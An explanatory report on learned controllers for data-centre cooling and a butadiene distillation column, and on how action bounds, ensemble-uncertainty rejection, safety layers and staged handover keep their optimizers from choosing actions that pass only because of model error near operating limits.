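# How deployed learned plant controllers were kept from exploiting model errors

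## How can an optimizer exploit the errors in its model of a plant?

A learned plant controller is software that runs industrial equipment using a model or decision rule that its developers fitted to data or trained in a simulator. Control engineers use "plant" to mean the physical installation being controlled, such as an office block's cooling system or a distillation column in a chemical works. Most plants run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Over the past decade, a few companies have let learned controllers make some control decisions, mostly to save energy, and have publicly described how they did it.

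The best-known case is Google's. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings to data-center operators, and a later version set them directly. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane then tried a related controller, BCOOLER, on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. In Japan, the industrial-automation company Yokogawa used a learned controller to operate two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber. The controller ran for 35 days in early 2022 and, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, is still in daily use.

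These controllers came from searching a model of a plant for the cheapest way to run it within a set of limits. Every such model is wrong somewhere, and if it wrongly predicts that a cheap action will respect a limit, the search will tend to find that action. This report uses "constraint exploitation" to mean choosing actions that look allowed and profitable only because the model is wrong near a limit. Google and Yokogawa write about safety, reliability and stable operation, and neither describes its work as preventing constraint exploitation. Reading their safeguards as a defense against it is an interpretation.

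### Setpoints, control loops and constraints

To get colder water from a chiller (the refrigeration machine in a large cooling system), an operator enters a setpoint, a target such as 45°F for the water leaving the machine, and a lower-level controller adjusts the compressor to reach it. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of a simulated cooling plant, describes the usual arrangement, in which a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller compares the sensor reading with the setpoint and changes an actuator, here the compressor speed, to shrink the difference, or error. PID control reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in error (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

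PID loops hold setpoints that something else has to choose. In large buildings this is usually a rule-based program called the sequence of operations, which also turns equipment on and off. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), the paper on BCOOLER, explains that such programs miss energy savings because there are very many possible combinations of setpoints, the best one changes with the weather and the building's load, and the equipment itself changes over time. In a chemical plant, a distributed control system (DCS) runs the loops, the alarms and the interlocks (fixed rules that block an operation unless set conditions hold). Many plants add advanced process control, software that typically uses a model of the process to move several setpoints together.

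BCOOLER took over the job of the sequence of operations. Yokogawa's controller works one level lower and sets the valve openings itself. Engineers call a quantity that a controller changes directly, such as a valve opening, a manipulated variable.

Every plant also has constraints. Luo and colleagues write the problem down formally, and the notation is worth a look because the whole difficulty is visible in it. At each five-minute step *t* the controller picks an action *a*, a list of twelve setpoints and on/off switches. The reward *r* is the negative of the energy that the chiller plant used in that step. The controller tries to maximize the expected sum of (discounted) rewards subject to two conditions:

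- *x* ≤ *a* ≤ *y*: each action lies between fixed bounds.
- *c*(*s*) ≤ *u*: some function of the later sensor readings *s*, for instance the highest water temperature over a coming period, stays under a limit *u*.

Software can guarantee the condition on actions by comparing two numbers before it sends a command. To check the condition on later readings, the controller has to predict them. Luo and colleagues report that they found this second condition impossible to guarantee, and that they designed BCOOLER to satisfy these limits "if the prediction model is correct". Constraint exploitation can happen when the model is wrong.

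### Why the cheapest operation often lies at a limit

A chiller moves heat out of the water that circulates through a building and into a second water loop, which usually releases it to the outside air in a cooling tower. The colder the chilled water has to be, the larger the temperature gap the compressor must work against, and the more electricity it uses to move the same amount of heat. Raising the chilled-water setpoint therefore saves compressor energy, and each additional degree adds to the saving. But if the water is too warm, the rooms get too warm or the servers overheat, so engineers set an upper limit on its temperature. A controller that minimizes energy will raise the water temperature to that limit and hold it there.

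DeepMind's simulated plant shows how strongly a reward for saving power can favor turning off the cooling. Chervonyi and colleagues built a set of practice tasks for reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a controller by scoring the results of its actions. The score for each step was 1/(*W*/α + 1), where *W* is the power that the system consumes and α is a scaling constant, about 1,000 kilowatts for industrial chillers. With α at 1,000, a plant that draws 1,000 kilowatts earns 0.5, and one that draws nothing earns the maximum of 1. In the easiest task, the controller chooses how many chillers to run, and no temperature limit applies. The optimal policy is to run none, and all three algorithms that the team tried discovered this within about 100 training steps. In another easy task, the controller sets the chiller's water temperature, and the optimal policy is the highest setting the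 simulator allows, 75°F, compared with a default of 48°F.

These answers are correct because the simulated tasks did not require the controllers to cool the building. No model error was involved. The tasks show which policies are optimal when the objective has no constraints. When Chervonyi and colleagues added a permitted range for the chilled-water supply temperature and ended the run whenever the controller broke a limit, the optimal policy became running one or two chillers, depending on the conditions, and only one of the three algorithms found it. Only the constraint specifies what the plant is for, so an error in predicting it is much more dangerous than an error of the same size in predicting the energy bill.

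Optimizers often push a setting toward a limit, but not always. At high load, two chillers running together use less power than one, both in the simulation and in data from a real facility, so the number of machines that uses the least power can be in the middle of the range. Warmer water also does not always reduce the energy use of the plant as a whole. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's data-center operators, told Gamble and Gao that the controller had learned to make colder water than normal in winter, which cut the energy needed for cooling inside the building. An optimizer in that situation moves toward the cold end of the range and may reach a different limit there.

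### Twenty candidate actions and one limit

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the water that reaches the building must stay at or below 45°F. A model predicts the temperature that each candidate action will produce, and the controller discards every candidate with a prediction above 45°F. The model's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5°F.

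An action that would really give 45.5°F breaks the limit by half a degree. It passes the check only if the prediction is at least 0.5°F (one standard deviation) too low, which happens 16% of the time. The check therefore catches about five out of six such violations, which is tolerable for a single action.

An optimizer compares many candidate actions. Suppose 20 of them would really produce 45.5°F, and the model's errors on them are independent. The chance that the check catches all 20 is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of the time at least one forbidden action gets through. Even if the list also includes acceptable actions, such as some that would really give 44.5°F, the optimizer picks the warmer, forbidden one because it is cheaper.

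The model is no worse in the second case than in the first, and its predictions are still unbiased over all the actions it evaluates. But for the forbidden actions that are wrongly allowed, its predictions are about 0.76°F too low on average, because only a large underestimate can make a forbidden action look acceptable. Choosing the best-looking result of a search therefore selects for error. Statisticians know the same effect from noisy contests, where the winner is usually not as good as its score.

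An optimizer can also evaluate far more than twenty candidates. Luo and colleagues had BCOOLER sample 100,000 actions within the action limits at each step. If 100,000 independent candidates would all actually give 47°F, two degrees over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is again about 96%.

Real errors are not independent, so all these figures are only illustrative. Similar actions go through the same network, so their predictions share errors from causes such as a drifting sensor or a kind of weather missing from the data. If half of the variance of the error were common to all 20 candidates, the chance of at least one violation getting through would fall from 97% to roughly 65%. If the error were identical for all of them, the chance would fall to 16%, the same as for one action.

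That is only partly reassuring, because shared errors tend to persist from one decision to the next. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a flaw that makes the model predict water temperatures half a degree too low this morning will probably still be there this afternoon. Shared errors therefore produce long stretches with few violations, followed by a period in which nearly every option passes the check and the optimizer picks the warmest one each time. Independent errors would scatter the violations, which an operator might notice and a thermal buffer might absorb.

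A model with a low average error can still mislead an optimizer. Jim Gao, then an engineer on Google's data-center team, fitted a neural network to operating data to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy that its computers use. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao reported a mean error of 0.004, or 0.4% at a PUE of 1.1. Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, advertised the same result as 99.6% accuracy. That percentage makes the model look slightly better than it is, because only 0.1 of a PUE of 1.1 is overhead, and 0.004 is 4% of that. The larger problem is that an average error over recorded operation describes only the settings that people had used, whereas an optimizer's purpose is to evaluate settings that they had not.

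In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a podcast interview about the company he later founded, Gao said that caution and hard-coded rules had confined operators to something like 0.00001% of the possible ways to run a data center. He didn't mean the number literally; his point was that there must be better settings among the rest. There probably are, but the model has no data to support its predictions about those settings, and caution keeps operators from collecting any. Chervonyi and colleagues list this among the standing problems of live facilities, where the controller must avoid overheating the site, cannot try every combination, and collects data that vary too little.

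A surprising recommendation may therefore be a real improvement that no one had thought of, or a model error that looks like one. It is hard to tell which by inspection. By Gao's account of the early trials, he and the operators at a data center in Iowa looked at the system's first decisions and concluded that it had learned the wrong thing. They tried the decisions anyway, and energy use dropped. With a worse model, their doubts could have been correct.

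### Two plants and two ways of optimizing

Google's plant is the cooling system of a data center, whose chillers, cooling towers, pumps and heat exchangers carry away the heat of thousands of servers. The controller sets temperatures and pump speeds and switches machines on and off. Gao told Sequoia Capital that the first system worked under the same constraints the engineers had already set for themselves, including the temperature profile, a minimum pump speed and a limit on how quickly a chiller may turn on and off. He noted that even a simplified plant with ten machines and ten settings for each has ten billion combinations.

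The system searches a learned predictor for the best actions. Gamble and Gao write that it takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and deep neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system then selects the actions that minimize energy use while satisfying the safety constraints, and sends them to the data center, where the local control system checks them again. In the 2016 version, one model predicted PUE, and two ensembles (groups of networks trained for the same prediction) forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended actions within the operating constraints (Google, 2016). This is the check from the worked example, and it relied on learned predictions, which can be wrong about a limit just as they can be wrong about energy.

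Yokogawa's plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points, and butadiene is hard to purify because the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature. According to Yokogawa, the level of liquid in the column and the supply of waste heat and steam that drives the separation both need tight control. Fluctuations in the level can reduce the quality of the product, and heavy steam use wastes energy and money. The plant's staff had tried to automate the two most important valves with both the DCS and advanced process control, but failed, partly because changes in the weather kept disturbing the column. Operators therefore worked the valves by hand and had to step in often. The staff say the learned controller operates within plus or minus 5% of the target level.

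In press coverage, "the JSR trial" and "the ENEOS Materials plant" refer to the same column. When the trial started in August 2020, the column belonged to the elastomers business of JSR Corporation. That business now belongs to ENEOS Materials, a member of Japan's ENEOS Group.

Yokogawa trained a policy, a rule that turns the current state of the plant into an action, before deployment instead of searching a predictor while the plant was running. Its engineers built a model of the plant on a simulator and trained the policy there with FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The policy was then refined further, and operators entered its valve settings themselves for a period before it took control of the real column.

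Model errors enter Google's method while the plant is running and Yokogawa's during training. Google's method optimizes afresh every five minutes using the plant's latest readings, and the predictions behind each choice can be inspected before anything moves. Yokogawa's method optimizes a policy in a simulator beforehand. If the simulator made the liquid level recover slightly faster than it really does after a cut in steam, the training score would repeatedly favor using less steam, and the error would be built into the finished policy. At run time the policy outputs only a valve setting, so there is no list of candidates in which to spot a suspicious choice.

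A simulator also does not correct itself, and its accuracy depends on its builders' choices. For DeepMind's simulated plant, Chervonyi and colleagues neglected heat losses to get a chiller model that they could solve. Their equation for chiller power followed the trend in a real facility's data, but matching it precisely would have required tuning four coefficients, and they state that their checks of the whole simulator were not exhaustive. Google's method has an advantage here if the developers keep retraining on fresh data, as Luo and colleagues did with BCOOLER every day. When an action that looked safe turns out to warm the plant, the reading goes into the next day's training set, though the plant has to run warm before the model can learn from it.

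A policy in training can flood a simulated column a thousand times without damaging a real one, and learn from each failure. This gives it experience near and beyond the operating limits, where a data center's records contain the least data.

### Is Google's system reinforcement learning?

Yokogawa calls FKDPP a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a label nobody disputes, but published descriptions disagree about whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao's 2018 post never uses the term and describes neural networks that make predictions and a system that selects actions. ZME Science (2018), reporting on the same announcement, said the algorithm uses reinforcement learning, trying different cooling configurations by trial and error. Chervonyi and colleagues list Google's 40% cut in cooling energy among examples of reinforcement learning in real cooling systems, although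 that figure comes from the 2016 system, whose recommendations people carried out by hand. Gao has used the label from the start. He told Sequoia Capital that he pitched the project to Google's leadership with a picture of a Go board beside a game controller, after watching DeepMind's AlphaGo program.

The argument against the label is that the published steps look like ordinary prediction followed by a search. This resembles model predictive control, which Rawat defines as repeatedly solving a control problem over a limited future using an explicit model. Google's system is similar but uses a neural network in place of the explicit model. Gao partly concedes the point. In the same interview, he defines the approach as solving a constrained optimization problem and says that reinforcement learning and control theory have arrived at the same place under different names.

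The best argument for the reinforcement-learning label comes from BCOOLER, whose core algorithm Luo and colleagues call similar to the one in Google's data centers. BCOOLER's networks also learn by plain regression, on the average power that the plant drew over a fixed period after each action. But each day the developers refit the networks to data that include the controller's own latest decisions, and the controller uses the refitted networks to make the next day's decisions. Luo and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, the classic reinforcement-learning loop of evaluating a policy and then improving it, carried out on the real building. The label is fair if Google's controller also learns from its own decisions in this way, but the reported similarity between the algorithms does not quite establish that it does.

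Calling a system reinforcement learning changes little about constraint exploitation, since a search over a fitted predictor will find the predictor's errors either way. But reinforcement-learning systems often explore, meaning they sometimes choose an action because its outcome is uncertain, and BCOOLER did this on purpose. Gamble and Gao's post does not mention exploration, and it describes discarding low-confidence actions, which fits poorly with the idea of a machine experimenting freely on a live data center.

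### Four kinds of measure

The published safeguards fall into four kinds. Action bounds limit the commands the controller can issue, whatever the model predicts. Rejection of uncertain actions removes candidates whose outcomes the model cannot predict with confidence, which Luo and colleagues judged by how far the members of an ensemble disagreed. A rule-based safety layer, such as the local control system that verifies each instruction to a Google data center, applies fixed checks and fallback logic outside the learned model. Under staged handover, the controller starts in advisory mode, proposing actions for a person to accept or reject, and takes direct control only after operators have some trust in its proposals.

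## How were the controllers' possible actions bounded?

The simplest safeguard limits what the controller can command. Luo and colleagues give the example of a chiller's temperature setpoint that may not exceed 42°F. The software can delete every candidate action above that. Unlike enforcing a limit on later sensor readings, this requires no prediction, so it works regardless of the model's accuracy.

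A limit on commands holds no matter how many candidates the optimizer tries. In the example of water at 45.5°F, the noisy prediction let a forbidden action through 97% of the time when there were twenty candidates. A cap on the setpoint lets none through, even with 100,000 candidates.

However, the guarantee covers only the command, not the plant's response. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the water supply, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water that the master sensor measured at 43°F. The supply water's limit of 45°F applied to the master sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply to 45°F. A cap of 45°F on the setpoint would have blocked this and wasted energy. If the chiller's sensor had read 2°F too low instead, the same cap would have allowed water at 47°F.

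So an engineer who sets an action bound is also predicting how the plant will respond. The engineer can leave a margin, but if the cap is too loose and the cheapest operation is at the cap, the optimizer will settle there. The sensor case also shows how hard it can be to recognize constraint exploitation from outside. A 47°F command when the limit is 45°F looks like clear exploitation, and it was harmless here only if the master sensor was the accurate one.

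Action bounds also keep the search near conditions the plant has already operated in, where the model has data and its predictions are more likely to be right. This is probably the main effect of the bounds that Google described.

### Google's narrower operating regime

When Google's controller began to act on data centers directly, its designers "purposefully constrained the system's optimisation boundaries to a narrower operating regime" for safety and reliability, according to Gamble and Gao. The designers acknowledged a trade-off between risk and energy savings. The data-center operators wrote the list of safety constraints that the controller checked its chosen actions against, and Gamble and Gao stress that operators kept full control of the boundaries.

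They published no figures for the boundaries, how far the team had narrowed them, or the savings lost as a result. They reported average savings of around 30% within the boundaries and said Google would widen the boundaries as the technology matured.

The narrower regime may have left out the choice of how many machines to run. Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER controlled the number of chillers and pumps, while the Google data-center controller they based it on did not. Yet Google's operators had told Gamble and Gao that the earlier recommendation system taught them to spread the cooling load across more equipment, which sounds like advice about that choice. Gao's account of the first system also included switching machines on and off. Google may have withdrawn such choices from the controller when it stopped needing a person to carry out its proposals, but neither source says so, and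 the descriptions may refer to different sites or versions.

Narrowing the allowed settings rules out the untried ones where Gao expected to find the savings. It also does not prevent model errors within the allowed range, for instance when a familiar combination of settings is used in unfamiliar weather.

### BCOOLER's twelve actions

Luo and colleagues list every action BCOOLER could take at one of their two sites and the range of each. Condenser water carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. In free cooling, the plant cools its water with cold outside air and leaves the compressors off.

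| Action | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three actions) | 40 to 52°F each |
| Number of chillers running their compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water pump flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of condenser water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled-water differential pressure | 12.5 to 20 pounds per square inch |
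| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Free-cooling water temperature | 42 to 52°F |

Many of these ranges are wide. The pump flow could vary nearly eightfold, and a cooling tower range of 40 to 100°F can't have excluded much. The chiller setpoint could go up to 52°F, although the limit on the supply water was 45°F in the sensor example. If that limit applied at this site, the setpoint range alone would not have kept the water cold enough, and a filter on predicted readings had to enforce the limit.

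The team set 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, meaning later sensor readings, based on earlier experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. BCOOLER was never to break an action constraint, but the team tolerated a small amount of violation of the observation constraints. The twelve ranges, each with a lower and an upper limit, account for at most 24 of the action constraints. Most of the others presumably govern how settings may change or which settings may be combined.

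These rules shrink the search roughly a hundredfold. Seven of the twelve actions are continuous. With only four trial values each, they give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and the five on/off counts multiply that by 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432, for about 7 million. Luo and colleagues report on the order of 10 million combinations before applying the action constraints and on the order of 100,000 after. The software builds each candidate one setting at a time and drops a partial combination as soon as it breaks a rule, so it never lists the roughly 99% of combinations that the rules exclude. If more than 100,000 survive, it keeps a random sample of about that size.

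Removing 99% of the candidates reduces constraint exploitation only modestly if it just makes the list shorter. Suppose, as earlier, that the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5°F and is independent for each candidate. Among 10 million candidates, the model will underestimate the temperature of about one by 2.6°F or more. Among 100,000, it will underestimate about one by 2.1°F or more. The benefit depends much more on which candidates are removed. A rule that removes the combinations nobody has run, where the errors are largest, helps more than one that removes the same number at random.

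The software also limits how far a setting can move in one five-minute interval. BCOOLER must change each continuous setting by a whole multiple of a fixed step size, because the equipment cannot follow finer commands, and no change can exceed a set maximum. The software draws candidate changes between the step size and the maximum from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of the change the same probability. If the smallest change were 0.5°F and the largest 4°F (invented numbers), a third of the candidates would move the setpoint by 0.5 to 1°F, a third by 1 to 2°F, and a third by 2 to 4°F. A uniform distribution would put only one candidate in seven in the 0.5 to 1°F range.

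Luo and colleagues chose this for efficiency. It let BCOOLER make fine adjustments most of the time while keeping a few larger moves available. Most candidates also resemble what the plant is doing now, which the latest sensor readings describe. However, a limit on each move can't prevent a slow drift. A setpoint that may rise by 1°F per step can still go from 42°F to 52°F in 50 minutes. The limit does slow the drift, and in that time the sensors may show that the water is warming faster than the model predicted.

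### Decisions the model did not make

The table includes the number of running chillers, but the learned model did not choose it. To prevent frequent cycling, the team let chillers switch on or off at most once every two hours. Before turning one off, a controller must therefore predict whether the remaining chillers can handle the load for the next two hours. Most of BCOOLER's other actions needed only 5 to 15 minutes of foresight, and the team gave its model a 15-minute horizon.

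A model with that horizon could lead the controller to turn off a chiller that the plant might soon need. At a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), one chiller uses less power than two, so an optimizer would favor turning one off as the load falls. The cold water already in the pipes may keep the supply temperature acceptable for the next 15 minutes, so the model would predict the saving and no violation. If the load then rose, the two-hour rule would keep the controller from reversing the decision. This could happen even if the model's predictions were perfectly accurate, because the harm would come after the 15 minutes they cover.

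Luo and colleagues used rules to choose the number of chillers, and the learned model then chose the remaining settings. They based the rules on engineers' knowledge of how many chillers are safe in a given situation and on the plant's past data. Their stated aim was to make learning easier, but the rules also stopped the optimizer from changing the number of chillers, one of the most attractive ways to save energy. Rules can be wrong too, but no optimizer is searching 100,000 alternatives for the cases where they are wrong. The live experiments were too short to measure the change's effect, so any energy savings it gave up are unknown.

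The team left the chillers' sequence, the order in which they turn on and off, out of the BCOOLER experiment because its timescale was so different from that of the other decisions. The sequence could change only every few weeks, and the chillers' running times had to be balanced over a similar period, so the model would have had to predict weeks ahead to choose one.

### Rules that forbade too much

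A bound that holds whatever the model predicts will also hold when the bound itself is a mistake. Facility managers can usually look at a situation and tell whether something is wrong with it, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance as a set of inequalities. They and Trane drew up the list specifically for BCOOLER. Some entries were complicated. One limited a temperature *t*₁ as follows:

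*t*₁ ≤ min(*h*₃, 3 + max(*h*₁, min(*l*₁, *l*₁ + (*h*₁ − *l*₁)(*o*₁ − *l*₂)/(*h*₂ − *l*₂))))

Some of the symbols on the right are measurements, and the facility manager chose the values of the others. The innermost expression falls linearly from *l*₁ to *h*₁ as the measurement *o*₁ rises from *l*₂ to *h*₂. If *o*₁ were the outside temperature, the rule would require colder water on hotter days, allow 3 degrees of slack, and never let the limit exceed *h*₃. That is sensible for a building, but with dozens of rules, some of which change with the weather, it is hard to know in advance which actions they allow together.

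Constraints that were reasonable individually sometimes ruled out every action when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each running chiller needs at least 1,000 gallons of condenser water per minute, that one pump may deliver at most 1,800, and that a second pump may not start for another hour. If the chiller rules now require two chillers, the plant needs at least 2,000 gallons per minute but may pump only 1,800, so no action is legal.

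The team discovered conflicts like these when BCOOLER produced no action in some control steps and control returned to the conventional program. The successive filters had removed every candidate action. The team traced this to constraints that contradicted one another, and fixed the problem together with Trane.

Other constraints left BCOOLER some allowed actions but excluded good ones. Luo and colleagues regularly compared its decisions with those of the conventional sequence of operations (SOO). Several times, the SOO had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. The team again worked with Trane to relax those constraints. In a few cases, limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers were violating them.

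Relaxing a limit because the optimizer would otherwise cross it risks constraint exploitation. For example, a model that underestimates the water temperature will also make the temperature limit look too strict. In these cases the team had better evidence, because the conventional program had already taken the forbidden action on the real plant. That evidence doesn't depend on the learned model, though it doesn't prove the action safe under every load. Comparison with the conventional program is less useful for limits that neither controller had crossed, because the only argument for relaxing them would be a prediction.

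Overly strict rules are also easier to find than missing ones. Conflicting rules leave the controller with no allowed action, and a needlessly tight rule shows up in a comparison with the SOO. A missing rule produces no error message, so if the optimizer does something people would have prohibited had they thought of it, they have to notice it in the plant's behavior.

A constraint can also have no effect if its limit and the sensor use different units. The team found such mismatches while cleaning the data. If an engineer sets a maximum of 45°F and the sensor reports Celsius, the check will pass until the water reaches 45°C (113°F).

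### Two valves in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa's controller on the butadiene column had a much smaller role. Conventional control already ran most of the plant, according to 石油コンビナート等災害防止3省連絡会議's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), a collection of case summaries from three Japanese ministries. Operators manually controlled only some steps that were strongly affected by outside disturbances. The learned controller took over two of the valves used in those steps.

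*スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of industrial-safety projects from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, lists an expected labor saving of about 70 person-days a year. That is about 6% of the 1,095 eight-hour shifts needed to staff one post around the clock for a year.

The policy's narrow scope itself limited its actions. It could not command any valve or pump other than the two it controlled, however badly it misjudged the rest of the plant, but it could still do damage through those two.

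The three ministries' summary contains the closest thing to a published bound on the valves. It says the developers were to restrict the range of the controller's outputs to match the equipment's safe specification, with the goal that the system should not bring about an operating state beyond it. The summary gives no numbers. It dates from March 2021, when operators still reviewed each proposal, and it describes an intended property of the system without reporting a test of it.

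Limiting a controller's commands does not guarantee that a liquid level stays where it should. The level changes at a rate proportional to the inflow minus the outflow, so a small imbalance accumulates. If a valve stays within its permitted range but lets the level rise by 0.1 percentage points a minute, the level will be 6 points higher after an hour. A range on the valve prevents extreme openings and limits how fast the level can drift, but the policy has to keep correcting the valve to hold the level.

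The only published figure for the level itself is the plus or minus 5% that the plant's staff gave Yokogawa, which they would like to reduce to about 2%. The sources do not state whether the 5% is an enforced limit or a result the staff observed, or what it is a percentage of. If the target were 50 on a gauge that reads from 0 to 100, 5% of the scale would allow readings from 45 to 55, and 5% of the target would allow 47.5 to 52.5.

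Three other accounts from Yokogawa give no numerical band for the liquid level, no range for the valve openings and no maximum speed for the valves. Yokogawa (2022) says that the controller kept the liquid at an "appropriate" level, and Yokogawa (2023) reports stable levels over nearly a year in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The third is *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by the Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa.

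The staff describe the 2% goal as an increase in the stability of the level, so the 5% seems more like a measure of performance than a hard limit. No restriction on the valves can guarantee that the level stays within 5%, so if that is a hard limit, something other than the policy must act when the level leaves the band. If the 5% is an observed result, it only describes how well the policy had been doing, and the level could leave the band without triggering anything. The staff expect reaching 2% to reduce the operators' workload further, so the level probably still takes some of their attention.

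## How did Google's controllers reject actions their models were unsure of?

Limits on a controller's actions cannot guarantee that a later sensor reading stays within its own limit, because the controller has to predict that reading. Google trained several neural networks to make the same prediction and treated disagreement among them as a warning. If ten networks predict almost the same water temperature for an action, they probably had enough data to predict it. If their predictions span three degrees, the data are insufficient, and a careful controller avoids the action or assumes the worst about it.

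A DeepMind patent contains the fullest account of the steps, and the only published settings are BCOOLER's.

### The method in DeepMind's patent

DeepMind filed the patent (US 10,643,121) in January 2017, after the recommendation system of 2016 and before Google announced direct control in 2018. Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*, describe a program that reads the data center's sensors and then goes through these steps:

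1. It turns each setting into a list of separate values. A valve that can open anywhere from 0.0 to 1.0, for example, gets the 21 values 0.0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on.
2. It lists every combination of these values. One example combines cooling-tower setpoints of 68 degrees, a bypass valve at 27 degrees, a pump speed of 500 revolutions per minute and ten running cooling units.
3. It runs each combination through constraint models, neural networks that each predict one quantity, such as the water temperature over the next hour. It discards the combinations that they predict will breach a limit.
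4. It runs the remaining combinations through an ensemble, in which every network predicts the data center's future power usage effectiveness (PUE).
5. For each combination, it adds a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of these predictions to their mean, and it picks the combination with the lowest total.

Listing every combination of settings quickly takes a lot of computation. Seven settings with 21 values each give about 1.8 billion combinations (21⁷), which is the scale Gamble and Gao meant by "billions" of potential actions.

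The networks in the ensemble disagree because they were trained on different data. The developers draw perhaps ten datasets from the historical records, sampling with replacement, so some records appear several times in a dataset and others not at all. They train one network on each. A dataset as large as the original contains about 63% of the distinct records. Where the plant has thousands of similar records, every network is trained on many of them, and the predictions agree. Where the only relevant records come from one unusual afternoon, some networks are trained without them, and the predictions diverge. The patent also allows networks with different architectures.

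Evans and colleagues want the PUE forecast to cover a long period, such as an hour, so that the program does not choose settings that look good at first but use more energy later. A very short forecast would favor relying on water that is already cold instead of chilling more.

The patent describes the penalty for disagreement only for the PUE forecast. For each limit, the program turns the constraint models' output into one final score and compares it with a threshold. Evans and colleagues do not specify how to combine several constraint models, so a designer could add a margin for disagreement there or leave it out. Without that margin, the controller could exploit errors in the constraint models, because a penalty on uncertain energy savings is not designed to protect a temperature limit.

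A patent describes designs that its owner wants to protect, and the owner may not run the same design. Evans and colleagues state that their details may be specific to particular versions of the invention, and they offer alternatives at most steps. For example, the program may use one model instead of an ensemble, rank by the plain mean with no penalty, or minimize water use or the electricity bill instead of PUE.

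### What Google disclosed about its data centers

The 2016 system did have separate models for its limits, the temperature and pressure ensembles described earlier. Evans and Gao (2016) write in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the PUE model was also an ensemble. Their post does not mention disagreement between the networks, although the team could easily have measured it with an ensemble for each prediction.

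By 2018, uncertainty estimation had become one of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. The controller calculated its confidence that each potential action was a good one and rejected those with low confidence.

Eliminating uncertain actions is stricter than the patent's penalty on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action has a predicted PUE of 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 1.09 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A penalty of one standard deviation gives totals of 1.08 and 1.095, so the controller would still choose the uncertain action. A rule that eliminates every action with a standard deviation above 0.01 would remove it, whatever its predicted saving. An optimizer picks actions with large predicted savings, and some of those savings are model errors, so a cutoff is safer if the measure of confidence is reliable.

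Gamble and Gao did not publish the cutoff or define confidence. They also did not say whether a "good" action was one that saved energy, stayed within the limits, or both.

### BCOOLER's algorithm

Luo and colleagues published BCOOLER's core algorithm in full and call it similar to the one in Google's data centers. At each step, BCOOLER ran roughly 100,000 candidate actions through an ensemble of ten networks. Each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 highest or lowest values that the constrained sensor readings would reach in that time.

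For each prediction, the software took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten answers. It then applied two rules, with the penalty α set to 1:

- Keep an action only if μ + ασ is within the limit for every constrained reading.
- Of the actions that remain, choose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for energy.

A lower limit, such as a minimum flow, needs the margin on the other side. BCOOLER thus applied the margin to the limits, whereas the patent describes it only for efficiency.

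BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 in a full day of control. In those decisions, it subtracted the uncertainty from the predicted energy use instead of adding it, which favored actions that might use little energy, and then drew one of them at random. BCOOLER had already removed the actions that failed the check on the limits, so exploration was designed to risk higher electricity use without putting the water temperature at risk.

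The random choice among actions may have been nearly uniform. Luo and colleagues multiply each action's score by 0.01 before converting it to a probability. If the scores are in kilowatts, which they do not specify, an action that scored 10 kilowatts better was only about 10% more likely to be chosen.

A month of operation produced around 10,000 training examples for the daily retraining. Gamble and Gao report over 80 million for Google's data centers by July 2018. BCOOLER's ten networks had the same architecture and learned from the same records. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data, so their disagreement came entirely from chance in training.

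### Three candidate actions

In an invented example of how the two rules work, the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, α is 1, and three actions have reached the final comparison.

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted highest temperature (°F) | Power plus margin | Temperature plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 405 | 44.5 |
| B | 380 ± 40 | 44.8 ± 0.6 | 420 | 45.4 |
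| C | 390 ± 8 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 398 | 44.7 |

Without margins, all three temperatures are below the 45°F limit, so the controller chooses B, which has the lowest power figure at 380 kilowatts. With margins, B fails the temperature check at 45.4°F, so the controller chooses C at 398 kilowatts over A at 405.

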